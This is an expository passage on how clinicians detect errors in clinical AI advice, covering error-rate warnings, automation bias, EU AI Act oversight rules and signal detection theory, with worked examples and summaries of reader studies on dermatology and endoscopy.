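# Knowing that a clinical AI makes errors and detecting which of its outputs are wrong

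## What it means to know that a clinical AI makes errors

Clinical AI systems use images, records or test results to produce an output about a patient, such as a suspected diagnosis or a risk score. A clinician usually decides what to do with it. These systems make errors, and regulators and researchers broadly agree that clinicians should know this. But a clinician who knows that a system makes errors may still fail to recognise one when it appears.

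Suppose an AI system labels 100 chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" and is wrong on 10 of them. The hospital tells the radiologist this error rate before she starts. She then knows that about nine in ten labels will be right over a long run of similar films, but she knows only that any particular film comes from a set in which one label in ten is wrong.

Suppose she acts on the figure alone and overrules ten labels at random. On average, she will correct one error and make nine new ones, raising the number of errors in the pile from 10 to 18. In general, overruling a share r of the labels at random leaves 10(1 − r) of the AI's errors uncorrected and adds 90r new ones, for a total of 10 + 80r. This total is lowest when r is zero, so if she knows only that the error rate is 10%, she should accept every label.

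She also looks at the films herself. Suppose she would read 80 of the 100 correctly on her own, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. Then both are right on 72 films, both are wrong on 2, only the AI is right on 18, and only she is right on 8. She can see the 26 disagreements, and here the error rate does help. If she knows nothing more about those films, she does best to side with the AI on all of them, which leaves 10 errors across the 100 films, compared with 20 if she always sides with herself. If the AI had been wrong on 30 films in 100, she would have been right in 24 of the disagreements and the AI in 14, so she would have done better to trust her own reading every time.

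So a stated rate can quite properly change what she does. It gives her no way to sort the 26. To finish with fewer than 10 errors she has to pick out some of the 8 without throwing away as many of the 18, and for that she needs evidence about the particular film or patient: the shape of the shadow, last year's scan, whether there is a fever. The 2 films on which both are wrong never show up as disagreements. (Two is probably optimistic. A film that is hard for the AI is often hard for her too.)

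Knowing how often an AI is wrong and knowing which of its outputs are wrong differ partly in degree. An error rate of 10 films in 100 is an average over a particular set of films. An error rate of 4 in 10 on films from patients with old lung scarring is also an average, but a radiologist can use it to decide which films deserve a second look. The narrower the group, the closer its error rate comes to information about an individual film. Most of the error figures and cautions discussed below apply to broad groups.

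### The advice and the reference diagnosis

A clinical AI's output may be a label, a number, a marked region on an image or a written diagnosis. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives the examples of a tool that flags lung cancer on a radiograph, one that suggests a patient is at risk of sepsis, and one that drafts a message to a patient. In each case the clinician accepts, rejects or revises the output. AHRQ describes this change of role as a move "from decision-maker to AI reviewer".

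The clinician formally makes the decision, but how much she decides in practice depends on why she agrees with the AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, regardless of who signs the report.

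Clinicians find out later, if at all, whether the advice was right. Researchers compare it with a reference diagnosis, the best available answer for that case: a biopsy result, the course of the illness over the following months, or the agreed reading of a panel of experts. Advice is *correct* if it agrees with the reference diagnosis and *wrong* if it does not. This is simple to apply to a yes-or-no label, but a sepsis risk of 30% is neither right nor wrong for one patient until somebody sets a cut-off above which the system raises an alert. An AI that marks a region on an image can identify the right disease but mark the wrong place. Expert panels also make mistakes, so some advice counted as wrong may have been right.

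Medicine is still in a fairly good position to determine which AI outputs were wrong. In their legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that for many decisions under human oversight, it will be difficult or even impossible to establish what the true outcome should have been. Nobody can measure how well people catch wrong outputs without knowing which outputs were wrong.

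With a reference diagnosis in hand, each piece of advice ends in one of four ways:

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | Correct acceptance | *Wrong rejection* (elsewhere "under-reliance") |
| Wrong advice | *Wrong acceptance* (elsewhere "over-reliance" or a "commission error") | Correct rejection |

A clinician who correctly rejects an AI's diagnosis may still make a different mistake, because rejecting a wrong label guarantees the right one only when there are two possible labels. With twenty possible diagnoses, the clinician still has to choose among the other nineteen.

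*Automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on automated output, leads people to accept many wrong outputs. AHRQ notes that it is a particular risk under time pressure or high workload. AHRQ distinguishes it from *automation complacency*, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, especially a highly reliable one. Neither is specific to AI, and Laux and Ruschemeier trace the research back to settings such as aviation.

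Two kinds of message are meant to counter these tendencies. A *warning* is a statement that the AI can be wrong, with no figure or reference to the case at hand, such as "This tool may make mistakes. Please check its output." An *error-rate disclosure* gives the overall frequency of errors, for example "This tool is wrong on 10 films in 100." A confidence score differs from both because it can vary from film to film. Recommendations often list these measures side by side. EDPS, for instance, suggests showing radiologists the confidence level of each AI prediction and also training them in the strengths and limitations of AI tools. The confidence level is about the case and the training is about the system, and there is no reason to assume they work the same way.

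### The basic experiment

Wrong acceptance is hard to measure during an ordinary day in a clinic. If the AI is wrong on one film in ten, a radiologist who reads 50 films sees about five wrong labels, so her wrong-acceptance rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. Adding false labels to the films of patients awaiting treatment would be unethical. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to read archived cases with known reference diagnoses, some paired with correct advice and others with deliberately wrong advice. The advice is presented as an AI's but need not come from a working system.

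EDPS describes one experiment of this type, published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Some suggestions were wrong, and on those mammograms the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

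Researchers who plant errors often make the AI wrong far more frequently than a marketed product would be, so that they can observe enough cases in which participants accept a wrong output. Participants may notice how often the AI is wrong and become more suspicious than they would be at work. The rate at which they accept wrong outputs is specific to those participants and that mix of cases, and it may not carry over to a clinic.

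Measuring how many errors the AI causes also requires a comparison without AI, because readers may make some of the same errors on their own. Suppose a reader agrees with 6 of 10 planted wrong labels. If readers who see the same films without advice give the same wrong answer on 2 of those 6, the advice accounts for about 4 of the errors.

In some studies, participants also give a first answer before they see the AI's advice. Researchers can then identify the *disagreement cases*, in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and count how often people switch and in which direction. This design is somewhat less realistic, because a radiologist who has already committed to an answer may treat the advice differently from one who sees the film and the AI's mark together.

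Researchers test a warning or an error-rate disclosure by giving it to only some participants and keeping the cases and the advice the same for everyone. They can then compare how often each group accepts wrong advice and rejects correct advice.

### Awareness as a remedy

Warning people that a clinical AI makes errors is inexpensive, and a vendor can do it without changing the software or knowing where the errors are. Warnings also fit the common arrangement in which a human reviewer is the last safeguard, but this works only if people review AI output effectively and consistently. AHRQ cautions that they do not always do so, and treats understanding the psychological tendencies involved as essential preparation for clinicians.

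The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, includes awareness of over-reliance in its rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, as amended to 27 July 2026. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. The same requirement covers overseers' ability to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output "in any particular situation".

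The awareness clause concerns the overseer's tendency to over-rely on the system, and the clause on limitations concerns the system. A radiologist could satisfy both and still not know whether the system has misread a particular film. She can override it in a single case, but she can use that power well only if she can tell which cases call for it. Article 14 also has no clause on the opposite tendency, to distrust good advice, although Laux and Ruschemeier list "algorithm aversion" among the biases that may affect human overseers.

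It is unclear why the legislators singled out automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found the clause already in the Commission's draft of 21 April 2021, but little in the legislative history to explain it. They believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. An opinion of the European Parliament had gone further than awareness, calling for safety by design and oversight based on appropriate training. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the awareness duty is enough. It falls on the provider, while the bias arises in the hospital that uses the product, under that hospital's workload and routines. They ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it.

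EDPS also doubts that operators' awareness of a system's limits is sufficient when the system operates outside the conditions its designers planned for, and says such systems need built-in safeguards as well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to set a clear standard for when overseers recognise automation bias. A signed training record would show that a radiologist had heard of automation bias, but not whether she accepts fewer wrong labels.

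The duty does not apply yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk obligations a few days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products such as medical devices. The Omnibus also softened a separate duty on "AI literacy". Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge of AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge.

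For medical devices, even the 2028 date is uncertain. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a Commission proposal that would exempt these devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission later applies specific ones. The Romanian news site Calea Europeană reported that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate existing device law, but asked for rules on human oversight of high-risk devices in health institutions. The full Parliament still had to vote, and negotiations with the member states would follow.

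The value of knowing that a clinical AI makes errors depends on how it changes a radiologist's decisions. Suppose that before any warning about these errors, she rejects 4 of the AI's 10 wrong labels and 6 of its 90 correct ones. After a warning, she rejects 7 of the 10 wrong labels, so she accepts 3 wrong labels instead of 6. If a study reported only this improvement, the warning would look successful even if she also rejected more of the correct labels.

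But her total errors also depend on how many correct labels she rejects. If she still rejects only 6, her total errors fall from 12 to 9, and she has become better at telling right advice from wrong, which signal detection theory calls discrimination. If she now rejects 21, her total errors rise from 12 to 24, and she has only raised her acceptance threshold, the amount of evidence she wants before she accepts the AI's advice. Does telling people that an AI makes errors improve their discrimination, or does it only raise their threshold?

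## Signal detection theory applied to accepting or rejecting advice

Signal detection theory measures discrimination and the acceptance threshold separately. It calculates both from the number of wrong labels and the number of correct labels that a radiologist rejects.

Psychologists and statisticians developed the modern form of signal detection theory in the early 1950s to study how people decide from noisy evidence whether a signal is present. A listener who answers "yes" every time an experimenter asks whether there was a tone will never miss one, even if she can't hear them. To measure her hearing, the experimenter must also ask when there was no tone and count how often she says "yes". Medical researchers later adopted the same approach to evaluate diagnostic tests.

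Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The overseer's task is to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs, and researchers can study separately how well she detects them and how readily she reports one. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built on this proposal and developed the model below, which gives equations for a person who accepts or rejects AI advice.

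### Two bell curves and a threshold

For each label, the radiologist forms an impression of how well it fits the film, the patient's history and her own reading. The model represents this impression as a single number, x, which is higher when the label looks more likely to be right. Correct labels tend to have a higher x than wrong ones, so the model uses two bell curves, with the curve for wrong labels further to the left. The curves overlap because a real pneumonia can be faint and a harmless shadow can look just like the pneumonia the AI reported. An x in this overlap could belong to either a correct or a wrong label.

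Discrimination, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The model assumes both curves have the same standard deviation. If d' is 0, the curves coincide and her impression is useless. If d' is 1, they overlap heavily, and at 3 they hardly overlap.

The acceptance threshold, c, is the value of x above which she accepts a label, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. At c = 0, she is as likely to accept a wrong label as to reject a correct one. She accepts labels more readily when c is negative and wants more evidence when it is positive.

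With the midpoint at zero, the correct labels centre on d'/2 and the wrong ones on −d'/2. Her hit rate is the share of the correct curve that lies to the right of c, and her false-alarm rate is the share of the wrong curve that lies there:

hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ(y) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below y, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. A higher c lowers both rates. A higher d' with the same c raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm rate.

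Nobody can observe x. Researchers observe the two rates and work backwards with z, the inverse of Φ, for which z(84%) is about 1:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account of these calculations. Applied to the earlier example of a radiologist who receives a warning, with 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, the formulas give:

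| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning: rejects 6 correct and 4 wrong labels | 93% | 60% | 1.25 | −0.88 |
| After, version one: rejects 21 correct and 7 wrong | 77% | 30% | 1.25 | −0.10 |
| After, version two: rejects 6 correct and 7 wrong | 93% | 30% | 2.03 | −0.49 |

In version one, her threshold changes but her d' does not. In version two, her d' rises. Her c also rises, even though she rejects no more correct labels than before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, and that midpoint shifts when the curves move apart. Values of c from two groups are therefore easy to compare only when the groups have a similar d'.

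Many researchers describe the goal as "appropriate reliance", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of as people's "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". d' measures how well people discriminate. Whether they act on that discrimination depends largely on their threshold for accepting advice, since a radiologist who discriminates well gains little from it if her threshold is so low that she accepts nearly everything.

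### What counts as the signal

Studies that use the theory define the "signal" differently, which changes the meaning of every term. Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal, so a hit means accepting correct advice. Langer and colleagues treat an AI error as the signal, so a hit means detecting an error, and bias is the tendency to report one.

To convert from Berger and colleagues' convention to the other, subtract each rate from one. The share of wrong advice that a person rejects is one minus her false-alarm rate, and the share of correct advice that she rejects is one minus her hit rate. Putting these shares into the formulas gives the same d' but reverses the sign of c, so a high c describes a sceptic under Berger and colleagues' convention and a credulous person under the other. This section uses Berger and colleagues' convention, so a higher c always means that a person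 accepts less advice.

A third convention, which is harder to convert, defines the signal as the event people are looking for, such as a malfunction or a disease. Douer and Meyer (2019) use it in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, as do Benk and Miller (2026) in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Benk and Miller asked 290 lay participants whether a given theme was present among 16 words, with various kinds of AI help or none. Here d' measures how well participants detect themes, and c measures how much evidence they want before they answer that a theme is present. Participants who received AI recommendations had a c that was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of participants without help, while the type of help had no significant overall effect on d'. This c is a threshold for reporting the theme, not for accepting the AI's advice. The clinical equivalent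 is the evidence a radiologist needs before she diagnoses pneumonia, whatever the AI suggests.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinician with a d' of 1 receives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are correct, and starts with a threshold of −0.8. The table compares her results with those she would get if she raised the threshold to 0, or if she kept it at −0.8 but her d' rose to 2.

| d' | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | All errors |
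|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 90% | 62% | 12.4 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 6.2 | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 96% | 42% | 8.4 | 2.9 | 11.3 |

Raising the clinician's threshold for accepting advice halves her wrong acceptances but makes her reject 17 more pieces of correct advice. Improving her discrimination between correct and incorrect advice reduces both kinds of error.

The clinician wrongly accepts 8.4 pieces of advice in the last row and 6.2 in the middle one. Counting only wrong acceptances therefore favors the middle row, where she has poor discrimination and a high threshold, although she makes nearly three times as many errors there in all. How much this matters depends partly on the purpose of her review. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight that aims to detect errors from oversight with the more demanding aim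 that the person and AI together outperform either alone. To meet the second aim, she must accept correct outputs as well as reject wrong ones.

If she accepted every piece of advice unread, she would make 20 errors. In the first row, with a d' of 1 and a threshold of −0.8, she reviews the advice and still makes 20.1, because she stops 7.6 of the AI's errors but introduces 7.7 of her own.

A clinician with a d' of 0 cannot tell wrong advice from correct advice, so she rejects it at random. If the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and she rejects a quarter of its advice, on average she avoids 5 of the 20 errors but also rejects 20 of the 80 correct answers. Changing her threshold changes how much advice she rejects, but on average she still rejects four correct answers for every error she avoids.

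### The best threshold

Adding up the errors treats both kinds as equally bad, and in medicine they seldom are. Let a wrong acceptance cost k times as much as a wrong rejection, and let p be the AI's accuracy. The average cost for each piece of advice is then

k(1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × (1 − hit rate)

If the clinician raises her threshold slightly, she rejects a few more wrong labels, each of which saves k, and a few more correct labels, each of which costs 1. The best threshold is where the savings and the losses balance. At that point, p times the height of the correct curve equals k(1 − p) times the height of the wrong curve. For two bell curves of equal spread, the height of the correct curve divided by that of the wrong curve at c is e to the power c × d'. Setting this equal to k(1 − p)/p and taking logarithms gives

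c* = [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln k] / d'

This is a special case of a general rule, which Douer and Meyer also use, that the best criterion equals the odds against the signal multiplied by a ratio of payoffs.

As common sense suggests, the best threshold, c*, falls as the AI becomes more accurate and rises as wrong acceptances become more harmful. Because d' is in the denominator, the AI's accuracy and the harm from errors should shift the threshold less for clinicians who are good at telling right outputs from wrong ones than for those who are poor at it. As d' approaches zero, c* moves to one extreme or the other, and the best policy becomes accepting everything or rejecting everything.

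In the worked example, p is 80% and d' is 1. If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is about −1.4, which is more lenient than either threshold in the table. It yields 18.6 errors, slightly fewer than accepting everything. A threshold of −0.8 is best if k is about 1.8, and a threshold of 0 is best if k is 4. Moving from −0.8 to 0 avoids 6.2 wrong acceptances and adds 16.9 wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile only if k exceeds 16.9/6.2, or about 2.7.

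A k above 2.7 is plausible in some clinical settings. If an AI labels a scan "clear", a clinician who accepts the label when it is wrong misses a tumour, whereas rejecting it when it is right means the patient has another scan. Most people would count the missed tumour as far more than 2.7 times worse. A warning that only raised the clinician's threshold would then be useful, even though her d' did not change.

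The same AI also labels some scans "tumour". For these, accepting wrong advice leads to an unneeded scan and rejecting correct advice leads to a missed tumour, the reverse of what happens with "clear". If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as an unneeded scan, k is 10 for "clear" and 0.1 for "tumour". With p at 80% and d' at 1 for both labels (though the AI's accuracy would usually differ between them), the best threshold is 0.9 for "clear" and −3.7 for "tumour". She should therefore be sceptical of a "clear" and accept almost every "tumour". A warning that the tool may make mistakes gives her no reason to treat the two labels differently. If it makes her more sceptical of both, she will overrule some of the tumours that the AI found.

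Douer and Meyer point out that a person should use a different cut-off after an alarm than when there is no alarm. People shift their cut-offs in the right direction, but *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) notes earlier evidence that the shifts are too small.

### Why a statement about the whole system moves only the threshold

A radiologist who has looked at a film has two things to go on: how often the AI is right in general, and her impression of this label, x. Bayes' rule combines them. In this model,

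log-odds that the label is correct = ln(p/(1 − p)) + d' × x

Only the second term differs from film to film. She learns p from an error-rate disclosure, and p affects only the first term, so her estimate shifts by the same amount on the log-odds scale for every film.

Suppose her d' is 1 and she believes that the AI is right 95% of the time. If one label gives her an x of 1 and another gives her an x of −1, she should judge the first 98% likely to be correct and the second 87%. The hospital then tells her that the real accuracy is 80%, so her estimates should drop to 92% and 60%. If wrong acceptances are harmful, the second may now fall below the level at which she is willing to sign. But she should still rank the first label above the second, and the order of every other pair in the pile is also unchanged. The disclosure changes only how high x should be before she accepts a label. It doesn't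 change x itself, so her d', which depends on how well x separates correct labels from wrong ones, stays the same.

Setting the threshold correctly reduces errors slightly in this example. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a radiologist who believes the 95% figure would set her threshold at about −2.9 and make 19.9 errors in 100. If she learned the true figure and adjusted her threshold, she would make 18.6. If her d' then rose to 2 and she adjusted her threshold again, she would make 11.2.

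A warning without a figure is less useful to her. She may lower her estimate of p, or think harder about the consequences of being wrong and so raise k. But "this tool may make mistakes" is equally true of a tool that is wrong on one film in a hundred and one that is wrong on thirty, so she has to guess how far to move. If she moves to 0 in the worked example, she overshoots and makes 30.9 errors.

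Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar separation without using bell curves. They also treat the AI's general accuracy as a prior belief, one a person holds before considering the case. They compare each participant with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always picks the cases in which following it has the highest expected payoff. The "discrimination loss" is the participant's shortfall against this ideal. The "reliance loss" is what the ideal decision-maker loses by having to follow the AI too often or too rarely.

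Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with AI advice. The participants followed the AI more often than was best, the usual pattern of over-reliance, but correcting that would have gained them very little because most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that designers should focus more on helping people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, and less on adjusting their overall trust.

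This argument covers only statements that apply equally to every case in the pile. If the hospital also gives the error rate for a narrower group, such as patients with old lung scarring, the first term of the equation differs between patients. A scarred patient's label can then drop below one that previously looked worse, and discrimination over the whole pile can improve. Giving separate error rates for "clear" and "tumour" can have the same effect.

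### Could a warning make people look harder?

A warning contains no information about the film, but it might prompt the radiologist to gather some. She could zoom in, open last year's scan or check whether the patient has a fever. Her impression would then be a better guide to whether the label is right, and her d' would rise. The argument above doesn't rule this out, because it holds her evidence fixed.

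The possible gain depends on what the clinician was doing before. If she already read every film with care, a second look at the same film will mostly repeat the first. Even if every look were equally informative and independent of the others, d' would grow only with the square root of the number of looks, so raising it from 1 to 2 would take four looks. A different kind of evidence, such as the patient's earlier scan, may help much more.

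If she was barely looking, the gain can be large. Suppose she accepts half the labels without opening the film, and reads the other half properly with a d' of 2 and a threshold of 0. Out of 100 labels, 80 of them correct, she wrongly accepts 11.6 and wrongly rejects 6.3. Her rates over all 100 give a d' of about 1.2 and a c of −0.8, so she looks much like an attentive but mediocre reader. If a warning persuades her to open every film, her d' rises to 2, and she wrongly accepts 3.2 labels and wrongly rejects 12.7. So the objection is strongest where the problem is complacency.

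One result from Benk and Miller's experiment is consistent with the idea that slower work improves discrimination, but it does not settle the question. The group that explored the evidence with AI tools that gave no recommendation took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people who received a plain recommendation. Its d' also rose most between the training puzzles and the test. But the groups did not differ significantly in d' overall, each phase had only ten puzzles, and nobody received a warning. The slow group also had a different tool, so the extra time may not explain its improvement.

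The other finding concerns stated accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants shown the AI's label and its overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those shown the label and a heatmap of the influential words, while reliance losses were similar. Guo and colleagues think the accuracy figure helped people tell when to follow the AI. This would count against the argument that an overall figure moves only the threshold, but the comparison does not isolate the figure, because only the other group had a heatmap, which may have misled people. Discrimination loss also differs from d', since it falls to zero for anyone who accepts all the advice, however poorly they can tell right from wrong. The AI was also so much better than the participants at spotting fake reviews that, as Guo and colleagues point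 out, even an ideal decision-maker gained little by consulting the human judgement.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning clinicians to a warning or no warning, giving them all the same cases and advice, and recording their hit and false-alarm rates. Suppose the unwarned group has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 62%, and the warned group has a false-alarm rate of 31%. If the warning only shifts the threshold, the warned group's hit rate should be 69% under the model. If it is 84% instead, the warning has raised d' from 1 to 1.5.

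To show that extra checking caused such a rise, the researchers would also need to record the time spent on each case and which images and records each clinician opened. They could give some clinicians a fixed viewing time and no access to further records. If the warning raised d' only among those free to look further, checking would be the likely cause. If warned clinicians spent longer and their d' stayed the same, the extra time was not producing useful evidence.

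### How the measurements can mislead

A clinician can agree with an AI without having accepted its advice. The radiologist in the earlier example reads 80 films in 100 correctly, and the AI is right on 90. Even if she never looks at the AI's labels, she will agree with 72 of the 90 correct ones and 2 of the 10 wrong ones. A researcher who counted agreement as acceptance would report a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a d' of 1.7 for someone who had ignored the advice.

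*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) separates the "agreement fraction", how often people agree with the AI, from the "switch fraction", how often they adopt its answer after first giving a different one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also counts reliance only in cases where the participant and the AI disagree. When participants give no first answer, Berger and colleagues estimate the rates by comparing people who received advice with a control group who saw the same cases without it.

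Analysing only the cases where the person and the AI disagree avoids that mistake but changes what is measured. In a yes-or-no task, the AI is right in a disagreement exactly when the person's first answer was wrong, so d' on these cases reflects how well people recognise their own mistakes when they can see the AI's answer. It may differ from the d' for advice in general, and researchers should not compare d' values between the two kinds of study.

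The AI's accuracy also differs between all cases and disagreements. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right in 77% of all cases. It disagreed with the person in 34% of cases, and was right in 21% and wrong in 13%, so it was right in only about 62% of disagreements. For a d' of 1 and equal costs, the best threshold is −1.2 at 77% accuracy and −0.5 at 62%. An error-rate disclosure normally gives the overall figure, so a clinician who applies it to her disagreements with the AI will accept too much advice.

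She can correct for this if she knows her own accuracy. For the radiologist above, the AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements. With a d' of 1 on these cases and equal costs, her best threshold is −0.8, and she makes about 8.7 errors in the 100 films instead of the AI's 10. If she and the AI were equally accurate, each would be right in half of their disagreements and the best threshold would be the neutral one, 0, as Berger and colleagues found.

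Another weakness is the assumption that both bell curves have the same spread. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate are just enough to calculate d' and c, so they can't also be used to check the assumption. Suppose the impressions from correct advice are one and a half times as spread out as those from wrong advice. A clinician with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 50% has a d' of 1. If she raises her threshold so that the rates fall to 50% and 7%, the formula gives a d' of 1.5, although her evidence has not changed. If the wrong advice has the wider spread, raising her threshold makes her discrimination appear to fall. Researchers can guard against this by asking how confident people are in each decision. Each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold and yields another pair of rates, and together the pairs show the shape of the curves.

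Averages over a group can produce the same illusion. Suppose two readers both have a d' of 2, but their thresholds are −1 and 1. Their hit rates are 98% and 50%, and their false-alarm rates are 50% and 2%. The averages, 74% and 26%, give a d' of 1.3 and a threshold of 0, which match neither reader. If a warning then moves the lenient reader's threshold to 1, the averages give a d' of 2. The group seems to have become much better at spotting errors, but the only change is that one reader has become as strict as the other. Calculating d' for each reader before averaging avoids this but requires enough cases per reader.

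Measuring d' precisely is often the hardest condition to meet, because wrong advice is scarce. For a reader with a true d' of 1 and a threshold of 0 who sees 80 correct and 20 wrong pieces of advice, the 95% margin of error on the measured d' is about ±0.6, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from the 20 wrong pieces. With only 5 wrong pieces, accepting two instead of one lowers the measured d' by about 0.6. If the reader accepts none, d' can't be calculated because z(0) is infinite, so researchers have to substitute a small positive rate. A small study that finds no significant change in d' after a warning may have had little chance of detecting one.

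## How well clinicians tell right from wrong AI advice without a warning

How much a warning can help a clinician depends on how well she could already tell right advice from wrong. The estimate of that ability based on the most data comes from Berger and colleagues, whose ten datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions in two of the datasets, and endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera) classified bowel growths in another two. In the other six, online participants judged such things as fake videos, news headlines and hotel reviews.

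Some of these clinicians had been given reason for caution. One group of dermatologists saw the AI's sensitivity and specificity next to its diagnosis, and the endoscopists had received general warnings about its accuracy. But none of the studies tested the effect of a warning, and their rates are the best available estimate of clinicians' baseline performance.

### The pooled rates

When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right. If it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, so they accepted 20% of the wrong advice. By the formulas in the previous section, these pooled rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, values that Berger and colleagues do not report.

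A d' of 0.43 is low. Given one correct and one wrong piece of advice side by side, a person with this d' would pick the correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The c of 0.63 means people wanted a good deal of evidence before they gave up their own answer.

In the 34 disagreements per 100 cases, the AI was right in 21 and wrong in 13. People finished with the right answer in about 7 of the 21 and 10 of the 13, or 17.5 of the 34. They would have got 21 right by always siding with the AI. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold (c) for someone with a d' of 0.43 is about −1.1, which would give 21.5 right answers. People who discriminate this poorly therefore gain almost nothing by choosing among the AI's answers. A warning that made them more sceptical would reduce the number they got right, to 16 at a c of 1. If their d' rose to 1 and they set their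 threshold well, they would get 24 right.

Berger and colleagues found that both d' and c varied greatly between datasets, so the pooled rates may not describe any one of them. The 34% may also be somewhat too low. In the four datasets where Berger and colleagues estimated acceptance from a control group, they set acceptance to zero whenever the whole control group already agreed with the AI. Most of those were probably easy cases in which the AI was right, so this choice would lower the acceptance of correct advice more than that of wrong advice.

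### A second reader in place of advice

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they differ, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles it. The researchers simulated this arrangement by pairing up the unaided answers already in the datasets.

The second reader produced higher accuracy than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. For the medical datasets the results were:

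| Dataset | AI accuracy | Cases that needed a second reader | Gain over AI advice, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 109 dermatologists | 80% | 33% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 83% | 35% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) |
| Bowel growths, 10 expert endoscopists | 79% | 20% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) |
| Bowel growths, 11 non-expert endoscopists | 79% | 25% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) |

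Two of the four intervals include zero, so the medical evidence is weaker than the pooled figure suggests.

Berger and colleagues explain the gain in two ways: people cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice well enough, and they follow too little of it. On the pooled rates, following too little advice explains nearly all of the gain. The second readers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right and 53% of those in which it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of about 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 of people who saw the advice, and a c of about −0.31. By the same count as before, second readers get 21 of the 34 disagreements right, as many as a person would get by always siding with the AI.

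Results differed between datasets. When people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, they were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI was right 87% of the time, so accepting more advice would have helped a lot. With book reviews, people were slightly more accurate than the AI and their threshold was already close to neutral. There, people with AI advice could have matched the second reader only with much better discrimination.

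### Endoscopists who followed correct advice more often

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In their study, 21 endoscopists watched 504 video clips, each showing one growth in the bowel, and said whether it was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous. At least two weeks later they watched the same clips with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The reference diagnosis came from laboratory examination of the tissue.

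Reverberi and colleagues conclude that endoscopists can separate good AI advice from bad. Correct advice multiplied the endoscopists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice divided those odds by 1.85. Overall, their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% with the AI's advice.

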